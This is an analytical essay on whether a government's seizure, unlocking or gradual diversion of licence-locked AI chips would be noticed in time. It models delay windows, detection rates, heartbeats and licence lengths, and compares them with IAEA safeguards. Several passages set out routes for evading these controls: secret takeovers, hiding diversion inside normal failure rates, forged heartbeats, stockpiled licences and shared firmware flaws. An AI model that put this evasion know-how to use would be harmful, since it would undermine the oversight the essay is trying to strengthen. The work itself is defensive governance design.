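# Whether a government's seizure or unlocking of governed AI chips would be noticed in time

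## What governed AI compute is and who would have to notice

Advanced AI systems run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI work needs. Analysts often measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match it. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators exchanging data at high speed, so companies house them together in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power supplies, cooling and networks. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train their systems, and as of 2023 fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

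Governed compute means AI chips that technical controls allow to run only under agreed conditions. AI chips are an attractive target for regulation because they are scarce and housed in a few known buildings. Some proposals require the continuing permission of several independent parties, so that no government can decide alone how to use the chips. A government that seized such chips would still have to break the locks, which would take time. That delay helps other people only if someone notices what is happening and convinces others early enough for them to act.

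### How a licence makes a chip depend on outsiders

A licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a governed chip stops or slows down. The simplest published version, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number to prevent reuse, and grants a fixed number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The chip counts down the cycles as it runs and halts at zero until it receives a new licence. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, enough to run a chip for roughly six to twelve days at one to two billion cycles a second.

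Governed chips need repeated permission to run because a regulator can't rely on an "off" command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so can block any message to stop but cannot forge a message to continue. It concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip in someone else's hands. The chips don't need an internet connection for this, since a licence can also be delivered on physical media (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

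A keyholder is a party whose cryptographic approval governed chips need before they may run. If there is only one keyholder, whoever controls it controls the chips. Suppose there are five keyholders and chips accept a licence only with three valid signatures. A government holding one key then cannot license its own chips, even with the help of a second keyholder. It also cannot shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, because the other four keyholders can still provide three signatures.

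If all five must sign, each keyholder has a veto over every chip in the system, but if any one signature is enough, a government with a key can approve its own chips forever. The research designs cover this range. Petrie suggested that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, sign each licence, mainly so that one stolen key would be useless. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that all or a majority of a set of governments must sign, and licences that any one government can sign alone.

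*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines the same problem for the firmware updates that governed chips would regularly need, and argues that big states would probably insist on a veto. The paper warns that a state that had secretly bypassed the locks on its own chips could then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's, which would stop working while its own kept running. Lowering the threshold for extending existing permissions would reduce that danger but make it easier for a small group to collude.

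No government or company appears to operate a multi-keyholder system of this kind. The proposal rests on a small group of research designs, most of which James Petrie wrote or co-wrote. His firmware version could in principle reach existing chips within about a year, but he concedes that it would be weak against physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny "security blocks" into each chip, each needing its own authorisation, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without destroying the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100-sized die. The third design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors and can restrict it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025)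 specifies that this processor should accept new rules only when enough pre-agreed stakeholders have approved them.

Intel already requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions, through a product called On Demand. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as evidence that the basic mechanism is in ordinary commercial use. But they list licensing by several parties at once among the questions for further research, and Petrie likewise leaves multi-party approval to future work. In a more recent survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 mechanisms for technical feasibility and placed enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature. Petrie and Aarne estimate that even after a manufacturer began serious work, chips with built-in controls would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungoverned ones at the frontier.

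### Three routes to the chips

Seizure is a government's taking of physical or legal control of the chips or of the company that operates them. Unlocking means making governed chips run without the keyholders' valid approval. A government can seize a data centre without unlocking its chips, which then stop when their licences run out. An operator that is a willing partner can also try to unlock the chips without any seizure. Circumvention means either act, or both, when the purpose is to escape the agreed controls.

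The crudest route is open seizure, in which soldiers or police arrive, or the government passes an emergency law and publicly takes over the operator. Everyone quickly learns of the seizure, but not necessarily of any unlocking, and the government has every reason to say that it is protecting a strategic asset and will respect the licences. This route also places the greatest demands on the locks. A tamper-evident seal deters a government that fears exposure, but against one that does not care, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly against a clandestine non-state project with about a billion dollars, and he calls a nation state openly unlocking chips in its possession the "ambitious" threat model.

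In a quiet takeover, the government gains control of the operator by secret order. The company keeps applying for licences and serving customers while a team on site works on unlocking the chips. Aarne and Petrie include secret tampering inside a known data centre in their list of attacks. The secret legal order is an extrapolation from that, but a modest one, since they also note that governments may be able to influence companies under their jurisdiction. This route is hard to notice because the chips under attack might be a small fraction of the total, and most of the site can remain honestly licensed for as long as the work lasts.

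In gradual diversion, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", a state sends some chips to a secret facility and blames breakage, theft or loss in transit. The excuse is plausible only if chips sometimes do go missing, so a low and well-documented rate of genuine losses makes diversion harder to hide. As an illustration of scale, a site that wrote off 1,000 chips a month could divert 10,000 in ten months, which is the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie's embedded design aims to prevent. If the lock works, the keyholders could make the missing chips useless by no longer licensing them. Diversion is therefore useful only to a government that expects to unlock the chips or has already done so. Barnett also warns that a state that foresees restrictions may stockpile unmonitored chips before the rules begin.

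Hardware-security researchers make a related distinction between covert adversaries, who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, and open ones, who don't care whether they are discovered. A government that quietly takes over or diverts compute is a covert adversary. It could hide its actions for as long as possible, then continue openly once someone notices.

### Home-grown chips and chips from abroad

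Where the chips came from affects who is watching them. If a state hosts the data centre and is also home to the company that designed the accelerators, it controls the police, the courts and the electricity grid around the site, and it may know the chip in detail. Petrie notes that nation states may have taken part in design and manufacturing and may have secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses. In his earlier firmware paper, he also warns that the manufacturer's signing key has to be as safe as the regulator's, because the chip trusts any software that key approves. Spreading licence keys among five parties achieves little if one government can give orders to the company that signs the software. The flexHEG rule about stakeholder approval for updates therefore matters as much as the rule about licences.

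A state using imported chips is in a weaker position. The exporting government would probably hold a key, could stop sending replacements, and might have negotiated a right to inspect. The observer with the most interest in noticing a seizure is then outside the seizing state's reach from the start. O’Gara and colleagues mention exports to countries where theft or resale is a serious risk as a use for licensing. The difficulty is in selling the chips, because buyers dislike depending on chips that someone else can turn off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Lennart Heim's observation that even allied nations might be put off, and argues that turning chips off should require multilateral authorisation. If importers stay away, the governed chips will be mostly in the countries that make them, where outsiders have the least standing to inspect them.

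### Who would have to notice

At least four audiences matter. Keyholders are the closest to the licensing system. They receive the renewal requests, and by declining to sign they can block renewal for every chip that is still locked. But Aarne and Petrie expect approval to rest mostly with major states or groups of states, with a vote perhaps for some multinational companies. A keyholder may therefore be an ally of the seizing government or have business in its country, and may prefer to ask a discreet question and accept a vague answer.

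Other governments have the strongest motive to look and the most power to respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these governments' intelligence agencies would watch AI researchers for sudden changes of behaviour, try to penetrate rival agencies and search satellite images for unexplained buildings, and would likely report what they found to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology. Rivals would want this independent check even if the host state were honest. Barnett notes, in discussing untracked chips, that a state may control its own hardware faithfully and still have to prove it to others, which is hard when some of the chips are on military sites.

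These governments would still be behind after discovering a rival's breach. Aarne and Petrie warn that where the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state may need quite a while to unlock its own chips, and the rival's lead would grow in the meantime.

The country's own courts and legislature also belong on the list, because a judge can order officials to stop and a parliament can refuse them money, without sanctions or a threat of war. Writing on governed chips concentrates on rival states and covers these institutions much less, so including them rests on general reasoning about how governments work. They can act only on information that reaches them. Even then, they might not raise an alarm. In a quiet takeover, one judge might have approved the secret order in closed session, so a court would have known from the first day.

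The public deserves more attention here than in most accounts of arms control, which put it last. Voters, journalists, investors and the operator's customers cannot switch off a chip, but they can make it politically harder for officials to continue and give the other audiences a reason to speak openly.

What one of these groups knows may not reach the others. A keyholder who sees a late renewal might phone the operator, be told it is due to maintenance, and raise no alarm. A foreign agency might learn about the unlocking from an informant inside the programme and be certain of it, but stay silent because it could lose the informant by going public. The country's own legislature would then remain unaware. A finding that somebody knew is therefore much weaker than it sounds, and it is more useful to ask which audience would see each possible sign.

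### A running example

Times and quantities are easier to follow with one imaginary site in mind. Several of its figures are assumptions, chosen for round numbers.

| Feature | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 H100-equivalents | The scale O’Gara and colleagues give for frontier developers |
| Power draw | About 100 MW | Assumption of 1 kW per chip, including its share of servers and cooling |
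| Approval | Three of five keyholders | Illustrative |
| Licence length | 14 days | Illustrative; Petrie suggests a validity of "days" |
| Delay window | 90 days | Illustrative |

The delay window is the time from when a state starts trying to break the locks until enough chips run freely to matter. Ninety days is the least certain number in the table, because nobody has built the full system and so nobody has timed a state's attack on it. The true figure could be much shorter or much longer.

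"Enough to matter" also depends on what the government wants. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which is a tenth of the example site or all of it, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie say that stealing a model that the locks confine to governed chips might require compromising just one device. The 90-day figure therefore applies to large-scale training. A government that only wanted to copy or run a model already on the site could finish much sooner.

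## How much of the delay is left once a sign appears

Outsiders would not have the full 90 days of the example in which to respond. Some of the delay window passes before anything shows, and more passes while people notice a sign, check it and announce what they have found. The remainder is the usable warning:

usable warning = delay window − head start − time to register − time to confirm − time to make public

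The head start is the part of the window that passes before any outward sign appears. A sign registers when somebody sees it and realises it is odd. Confirming it means ruling out innocent explanations, and making it public means getting other people to hear and believe the finding. The subtraction assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If a newspaper published the story before any official had confirmed it, the steps would overlap and outsiders would lose less time.

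A seizure or unlocking is noticed in time only if the usable warning is longer than the response takes. The formula keeps response time as a variable because a judge can issue an order within days, while governments may need months to agree on sanctions. Examples that need a number use 30 days.

### Open seizure and quiet takeover

Every number in this table is an assumption, in days, for the imaginary site with 100,000 chips.

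| | Open seizure | Quiet takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Delay window | 90 | 90 |
| Head start | 0 | 60 |
| Time to register | 1 | 14 |
| Time to confirm | 3 | 14 |
| Time to make public | 3 | 14 |
| Usable warning | 83 | −12 |

In the open seizure, soldiers at the gate are in the news within a day, and a 30-day response fits easily into the 83 days that remain. The three days for confirmation are the least certain entry, because work on the locks would be much harder to see than the soldiers. If other governments spend 60 days believing a promise to respect the licences, the usable warning drops to 26 days, and the 30-day response comes too late.

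In the quiet takeover, the first outward sign appears on day 60. Somebody notices it on day 74 and confirms it on day 88, which leaves them two days to act privately before the chips start running freely on day 90. The public learns of the sign on day 102, 12 days later.

A late warning may still be somewhat useful, because training a model on the unlocked chips also takes time. Petrie and Aarne describe two large training runs from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which lasted 54 and 56 days. A run of that length starting on day 90 would end about six weeks after the public found out, but other runs could be much shorter or longer.

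### Why the head start matters so much

In the quiet case, even if watchers registered, confirmed and published the first sign on the day it appeared, they would have only 30 days of warning. Cutting each of the three lags from 14 days to seven would leave nine days of usable warning. Halving the head start instead, and keeping the 14-day lags, would leave 18. With 14-day lags, a head start of 48 days or more leaves no usable warning.

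The visible phase is the time from the first outward sign until enough chips run freely. It equals the delay window minus the head start, so it doesn't depend on when work on the locks began. If engineers had started a year earlier, the delay window and the head start would both be a year longer, and the difference would be the same. Outsiders therefore need an estimate of the visible phase, but not the history of the project.

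A long head start is plausible because the early work needs very few chips. A small team can study a handful of samples in an ordinary laboratory while the data centre keeps running with valid licences and normal power use. Even if outsiders learned about the laboratory, they might not think it suspicious. Aarne and Petrie propose a programme that would give security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, so that they find flaws early. The programme is sensible, but it means that a laboratory full of opened chips could be doing exactly what the agreement encourages. Aarne and Petrie also rank private research into ways round the controls among the milder forms of uncooperative behaviour, and secret training of a forbidden model among the most serious.

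Preparation also shortens the warning from an open seizure. The table's head start of zero assumes that the government starts thinking about the locks on the day its soldiers arrive. If it spent 60 days on samples first, the usable warning would fall from 83 days to 23, although outsiders would see the same events. Even 23 days may be too high, because a government could do the research secretly with a small group, then seize the site and finish the job with a larger one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a secret state operation might involve hundreds of specialists, while a state that had openly broken its commitments could assign thousands of technical experts.

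For the same reason, stronger locks do not always give more warning. Suppose better engineering doubles the delay window to 180 days. The usable warning in the quiet takeover rises from −12 days to 78 if all the extra time falls in the visible phase, stays at −12 if it all falls in the laboratory, and rises to 18 if both phases double. Designers who want outsiders to have time to respond should therefore prioritize slowing the last, visible phase.

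Compulsory updates could make laboratory work less reliable. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the chips' firmware should expire, perhaps after one month at first and after three months once the system is stable. A 90-day project would almost always run into at least one expiry date, and a weakness the team had found might disappear with the old version. But an update removes only the flaws that its developers know about or happen to change, and it cannot fix a weakness in the physical enclosure.

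### From one chip to thousands

A method that works on one chip may be slow to repeat. If engineers have to open every chip, the pace depends on how often they succeed, how much equipment they have, and the time and cost of each attempt, according to Petrie and Aarne. For example, a workshop that handled 500 chips a day and ruined one in five would produce 400 working chips a day. It would need 25 days to reach 10,000, the lower of the two figures for training a frontier model. Processing the whole site would take 200 days and leave 80,000 usable chips. Work on this scale is hard to hide completely because thousands of accelerators go out of service and a large staff has to handle them.

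Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a weakness in the chips' shared software or firmware that would let a state compromise large numbers of devices very fast. The first success might then take 88 days and the other 99,999 chips only two more. The visible phase would last two days, but even reactions as quick as those in the open seizure would take seven, leaving a usable warning of −5 days. Watching the data centre more closely would not help much, because almost everything would have happened somewhere else. Only signs from the research itself, such as a report from a member of the team, could come early enough.

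The flexHEG design goals reflect this difference. Petrie and Aarne want the system to be "secure" against attacks that leave the hardware intact, because those scale, but only "resistant" to attacks that break into it. If designers met both goals, a state would have to break into the hardware, which is slow and visible. But nobody outside the state's programme would know whether it had found a flaw that the chips share. The visible phase would probably last either weeks or almost no time, so an average of the two would be a poor guide.

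### Several signs at once

Fixed lags are convenient for arithmetic, but signs do not register on schedule. A more realistic model gives each sign a daily rate, written λ. For small values, λ is roughly the chance that the sign registers on any given day, so a rate of 0.01 means about 1%. The chance that this sign stays unnoticed for t days is exp(−λt). If several signs are independent, the chance that all of them stay unnoticed is the product of the separate chances, which is exp(−Σλt), where Σλ is the sum of the rates. The chance that at least one registers within t days is therefore:

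1 − exp(−Σλt)

Suppose four signs each have a rate of 0.01 per day, or 0.04 together. In the quiet takeover, the visible phase lasts 30 days and confirming and publishing take 28, so a sign has to register within two days to give any warning. The chance of that is about 8%. If confirming and publishing took seven days each, the window would be 16 days and the chance would be 47%. If those steps still took 28 days but the head start were 30 days instead of 60, the window would be 32 days and the chance would be 72%. With a single sign, the chance over the same 32 days would be only 27%, so more signs help, but they help little when the visible phase is short.

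The rates would also change as the work grew, because opening ten thousand chips attracts more attention than opening ten. When rates vary, the sum of each day's rates replaces Σλt in the formula. The head start is then the period in which all the rates are close to zero.

Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly selecting one in every 1,000 newly made devices for thorough examination. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of selecting at least one would be about 63%. With 100 compromised devices, it would be about 10%. These figures assume that the selection is truly random, and someone who controlled it could keep every compromised device from being tested.

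The formula depends heavily on independence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification as "largely independent". The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The paper uses "independent" to mean that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. That is valuable, but it is different from statistical independence, which requires that one layer's failure not make another's more likely.

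Some of these layers would probably fail together. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. A government that chose a small, loyal team would weaken both. Moving the work to an unwatched building would defeat both the network taps and the power meters at the declared site.

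If a single cause can suppress all the signs, it limits the chance of detection. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government has found a way to suppress all four signs in the example. The chance that one registers within 32 days then falls from 72% to 51%, and the chance within 90 days falls from 97% to 68%. The chance can never exceed 70%, however long the watchers wait or however many similar signs they add. To raise that limit, they need a sign that the same method would not suppress.

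### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. According to the 2001 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time.

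The same edition gives three goals for timely detection in states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material or activity. It may allow longer in other states. "Direct-use" material can go into a weapon without further enrichment, and "irradiated" material is still inside used reactor fuel. The last column is the conversion time minus the detection goal, which is the time that would be left if inspectors took the full time allowed.

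| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use metal | 7–10 days | One month | About −23 to −20 days |
| Other unirradiated direct-use material | 1–3 weeks | One month | About −23 to −9 days |
| Irradiated direct-use material | 1–3 months | Three months | −2 months to 0 |
| Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year | −9 months to 0 |

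An inspection that only just met its goal would thus leave no time, even before anyone confirmed or announced the result. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) makes this criticism of the first two rows. Cochran found the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable, partly because American scientists seem to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the goal was a month. He also argued that both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

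The agency has since moved towards plans tailored to each state. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the conversion times but drops the entry that set the three fixed goals, and now describes detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon. According to a 2017 book from the American think tank FDD, internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals, but the agency's annual safeguards report no longer showed outsiders whether inspectors had met them.

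The agency's most useful idea for governed chips is how it treats a state's head start. Its conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process on dummy parts and finished the bomb's non-nuclear components. The agency then bases its deadlines on how long the remaining work would take. For chips, the equivalent would be to assume that the state already has a method that works on samples, and to plan inspections around the time it would need to apply that method to thousands of chips. That assumption is pessimistic, but it spares inspectors from having to guess what the state has done in secret.

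When the agency plans how much material to sample, it counts a 90% chance of detection as high and 20% as low, and it usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Reaching 90% within the 32 days of the earlier example would take a combined daily rate of about 0.072, nearly double the 0.04 that four signs provided. But adding signs also makes false alarms more likely. Four independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 19% chance of producing at least one, and investigating false alarms delays the confirmation of a real alarm.

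Detection that comes too late to prevent a violation may still deter one. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers, each deciding whether to cheat on an AI agreement. Neither gains by cheating first as long as:

u × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here u is the value of winning an AI race compared with the value of continued cooperation, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins. If u is 1.5 and d is 0.1, cooperation holds as long as p is below 0.74. If u is 2, the limit drops to about 0.56. Aarne and Petrie expect p to be close to 0.5 when detection is fast and much higher when the cheater can build a large lead before being detected. The model does not measure time in days, so we cannot use it to work out how much usable warning would deter a government.

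### How long the locks would hold

Weapons programmes have provided some evidence about conversion times, so nuclear inspectors can base their deadlines on them. There seems to be no published estimate of how long a state would need to defeat the protections on governed chips, whether on the first chip or on ten thousand.

Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough if the cost of getting round it outweighs the benefit for most actors in most circumstances, but that standard can't be converted into days of delay. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers, including the chips' own security features, can probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. It would be prudent to assume that the locks on chips without those improvements add little delay.

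Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list some 400 questions that need research. A related one is how long an actor would take to complete key AI activities, such as making AI chips domestically, building a data centre or reaching a given level of AI capability. Unlocking governed chips would be a natural addition to these examples.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while the participating states develop tamper-resistant controls. Until those controls were in place, a state that expelled the inspectors could presumably use its chips at once, so the delay window would be close to zero. Other states would have only as long as the forbidden training took to respond.

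Timed trials could replace some of the guesswork. Aarne and Petrie already want intelligence agencies and other groups to attack the chip production process with permission and earn rewards for succeeding. Testers could do the same with sealed chips and record how long the first chip took and how long each later chip took. The time for later chips would matter more for warning, because it would help show how long the visible phase might last. The trial would give only an upper limit on how long the locks hold, because a state with more people or inside knowledge of the design might be faster.

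## Missed licence renewals and heartbeats

The licensing system could give keyholders an early sign of a seizure or unlocking, because governed chips need their permission repeatedly. If a site that has applied for licences every fortnight stops applying, something has changed. How much keyholders can learn from that depends on how often they expect to hear from the chips and who controls the messages.

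### One licence cycle

Petrie's embedded design sets out the cycle in detail. Each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and withholds the part of the chip's work that it controls.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner forwards it to the keyholders.
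3. If the keyholders approve, they sign a licence for that nonce. At the example site, three of the five have to sign.
4. The block checks the signatures against public keys fixed in its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches its nonce.
5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and lets the chip work. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the work until another licence arrives.

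The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 bits, and Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one is about 10^-25.

These licences expire through use, not on a set date. An idle chip keeps its allowance, so it could go months without requesting a renewal and still be within the rules. A calendar expiry would prevent that, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back. Losing power wipes the allowance, so anyone who unplugs the chips and moves them to another building needs new licences before they will run there.

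The 2024 firmware design uses serial numbers instead of nonces. This requires only security features that the H100 already appears to have, but it also lets a regulator sign a year's licences in advance and hand them over together. With security blocks, nobody can sign a licence until the block has generated its nonce.

FlexHEG's second processor could add an attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and firmware, to a renewal request. If firmware versions expired, keyholders would have another date on which to expect contact from the site.

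### Licence requests and heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular signed message showing that a chip or site is present. It does not authorise the chip to run, so a chip that misses one keeps running. Heartbeats can therefore be far more frequent than licence requests. With hourly heartbeats and 14-day licences, a chip would send 336 heartbeats for every licence.

The difference between licence renewals and heartbeats matters most when a site suddenly goes silent. If soldiers cut the site's connection the day after every chip had renewed, no licence request would be due for another 13 days, but keyholders would notice the first missing heartbeat within an hour.

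Keyholders would probably wait for more than one missed heartbeat. If the network lost one heartbeat in 1,000 at random, the 100,000 chips would produce 2,400 false alarms a day. Reacting only to three misses in a row from the same chip would reduce this to about one every 14 months, but would delay the keyholders' response by two hours.

Licence requests could give some of the same warning as an hourly heartbeat if the site staggered them. If 100,000 chips renewed evenly over 14 days, about 7,100 would apply each day, or nearly 300 an hour, so an hour without any requests would be very unusual. But operators might prefer to renew every licence at once, especially at an isolated data centre where somebody has to carry the requests out by hand. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces takes about 10 kB of data per chip, or roughly 1 GB for 100,000 chips, which would fit on a memory stick.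 He notes that even this small flow may worry owners who fear that the chips could leak data. An hourly heartbeat would worry them more, because it needs a permanent connection.

If signatures from three of the five keyholders are enough, an operator could send every request to the same three. The other two would receive no requests in normal times, so they wouldn't notice when the requests stopped. Sending every request and heartbeat to all five would solve this without requiring more signatures, and a public log of licences would have a similar effect.

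### Why silence is hard to interpret

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem for decades. In a network with no upper limit on message delays, the other computers can't tell a crashed computer from one whose messages are slow, because in both cases nothing has arrived. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg gave each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the computers it suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, and the detector may revise it.

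Chandra and Toueg classified these detectors by two properties. Completeness requires a detector to eventually suspect crashed computers and keep suspecting them. Accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. A detector can trivially achieve completeness alone by suspecting every computer, or accuracy alone by suspecting none, but achieving both is difficult.

A common method is to suspect a computer after a set period of silence and to lengthen that period after each false suspicion. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the period eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop.

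The method is less reassuring for a seizure. It guarantees only that a failure will be detected eventually, but keyholders need to detect a seizure within the delay window. The theory also assumes that a failed computer stops sending messages for good, whereas a seized site may keep sending them. An adversary operating the site could also arrange a few harmless outages so that the keyholders lengthen their waiting period. It would be safer for them to agree a fixed limit in advance.

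The length of a silence does carry some information. Suppose the example site loses its connection four times a year, and the outages follow an exponential distribution with an average length of six hours. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of a seizure that silences the site permanently. Once the site has been silent for t hours, the chance that the cause is a seizure is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 4 × exp(−t/6))

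The chance of a seizure is about 0.3% after one hour of silence, 12% after a day and 88% after two days. The inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common long outages are. If one outage in 20 took more than two days to repair, because of a fire or flood for example, the chance of a seizure after two days of silence would be only about 5%.

Checking other sources is therefore more useful than waiting longer. Keyholders could check whether other sites on the same cable have gone offline, or telephone someone they know at the data centre. Petrie suggests satellite links as an emergency way to deliver licences, and these could carry heartbeats too. A damaged cable would not explain why the cable and the satellite link both failed in the same hour. A site that still draws full power after its last licence has lapsed would be another clue.

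### Scattered failures and a silent site

Chips fail routinely, so keyholders need to know how many failures are normal. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 chips fail on an average day, each independently of the others. The daily number of failures would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Most days would have between 11 and 29 failures, and a day with 40 or more would occur about once in 50 years.

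If every chip at a site stops reporting at once, keyholders can rule out coincidence. The cause must be something the chips share, such as the power supply, the network, the reporting software or an operator who is no longer willing to report. Keyholders will know within hours that they should ask which of these it was.

Patterns between these extremes could also be informative. A cooling failure would silence neighbouring racks and could happen at any hour. If racks instead went silent one after another during working hours, people might be removing the chips.

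Heartbeats could expose a state breaking into chips on a large scale. To open 10,000 chips in the 30-day visible phase of the quiet takeover, engineers would have to take about 333 out of service every day, nearly 17 times the usual number of daily failures. Unless someone faked the missing heartbeats, keyholders would have good reason to ask questions after the first day.

Slow diversion is much harder to detect. If the operator removed five extra chips a day and reported them as broken, the monthly total would rise from 600 to 750. Ordinary variation in a monthly total is only about 25, so the increase would stand out if keyholders knew the true failure rate, but they probably wouldn't know it. An ageing set of chips or a bad batch could plausibly break 25% more often, which would explain all 150 extra reports.

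Collecting 10,000 chips at five a day would take more than five years. Diverting 1,000 a month, as in the earlier illustration, would raise the monthly total from 600 to 1,600, which a site would struggle to blame on a bad batch for long. Heartbeats therefore limit how fast a site can divert chips. But they do little to stop it from diverting a few dozen, which could be enough for a laboratory looking for a weakness in the locks.

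### How long a licence should last

Short licences give keyholders more chances to notice a missed renewal. In a 90-day delay window, a chip with 14-day licences has to renew six or seven times, while a chip with a 90-day licence renews only once, possibly on the last day.

Short licences also make innocent outages expensive. Suppose the chips run constantly, their renewal dates are evenly spread, and the site cannot reach the keyholders for D days. If each licence lasts L days, and L is longer than D, the average chip stands idle for:

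D² / (2L) days

If the outage is longer than the licence, the average loss is D − L/2 days. The table applies this to a three-day outage at the example site.

| Licence length | Renewals due in 90 days | Chip-days lost in a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 250,000 |
| 14 days | 6 or 7 | About 32,000 |
| 90 days | 1 | 5,000 |

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, again an illustrative figure, the loss would be about $12 million with one-day licences, $1.5 million with 14-day licences and $240,000 with 90-day licences. The real cost could be higher because a large training run synchronises thousands of chips, and losing some of them can stop the rest.

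Petrie suggests an interval of days between licences, so that there is time to restore communication by another route. In his calculations, however, he variously assumes two licences a day, one a day, and one a month for a variant that uses no cryptography.

Operators could reduce disruption from outages by renewing licences early. If every chip applied for renewal with half of its 14-day licence left, the site could lose contact for a week without any chip stopping. But the same reserve would let a dishonest operator, or a government that seized the site, run every chip for at least a week without new approval from the keyholders. Chips that had renewed recently could run for longer.

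If keyholders issue licences in advance, the gaps between requests could be very long. An isolated military data centre might ask for six months of licences at once, so no request would be due during a 90-day window. The firmware design would allow this, because the operator could store the signed files and load them one by one. Petrie's blocks would not accept licences prepared before the nonce exists, but each valid licence adds to the allowance, so keyholders would have to cap the total to stop an operator that applied often from building up a reserve.

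As a compromise, keyholders could issue fairly long licences and treat several hours of missing heartbeats as a reason to investigate, without stopping any chips. An outage would then lead only to a telephone call with the operator, and keyholders would still notice a silent site quickly. But if they confirmed a seizure, they could not stop the chips until the licences ran out.

### When the messages look normal

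A quiet takeover need not cause any missed renewals or heartbeats. The operator's staff keep sending renewal requests and heartbeats, and keyholders sign on time because they have no reason not to. In the running example, this could continue for the whole 60-day head start.

If the government found a flaw in software that all the chips share, it could unlock them in their racks while they kept sending heartbeats and applying for licences they no longer needed. Renewals and heartbeats would therefore reveal large-scale work on the hardware, but not unlocking through software, which is much faster. Signatures have a similar weakness, since a keyholder who signs under threat produces the same signature as one who signs willingly.

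Heartbeats may also be forged. A chip must hold a private key to sign them, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract such keys. Another computer could then sign heartbeats as that chip, even after the chip had been taken apart. Petrie's main design has no such secret to extract, because a chip needs only public keys to check a licence.

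Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. Nobody yet knows how well it would work on 100,000 chips whose owner wanted it to fail. Even a perfect fingerprint would confirm only that the right chip had responded, not who controlled it.

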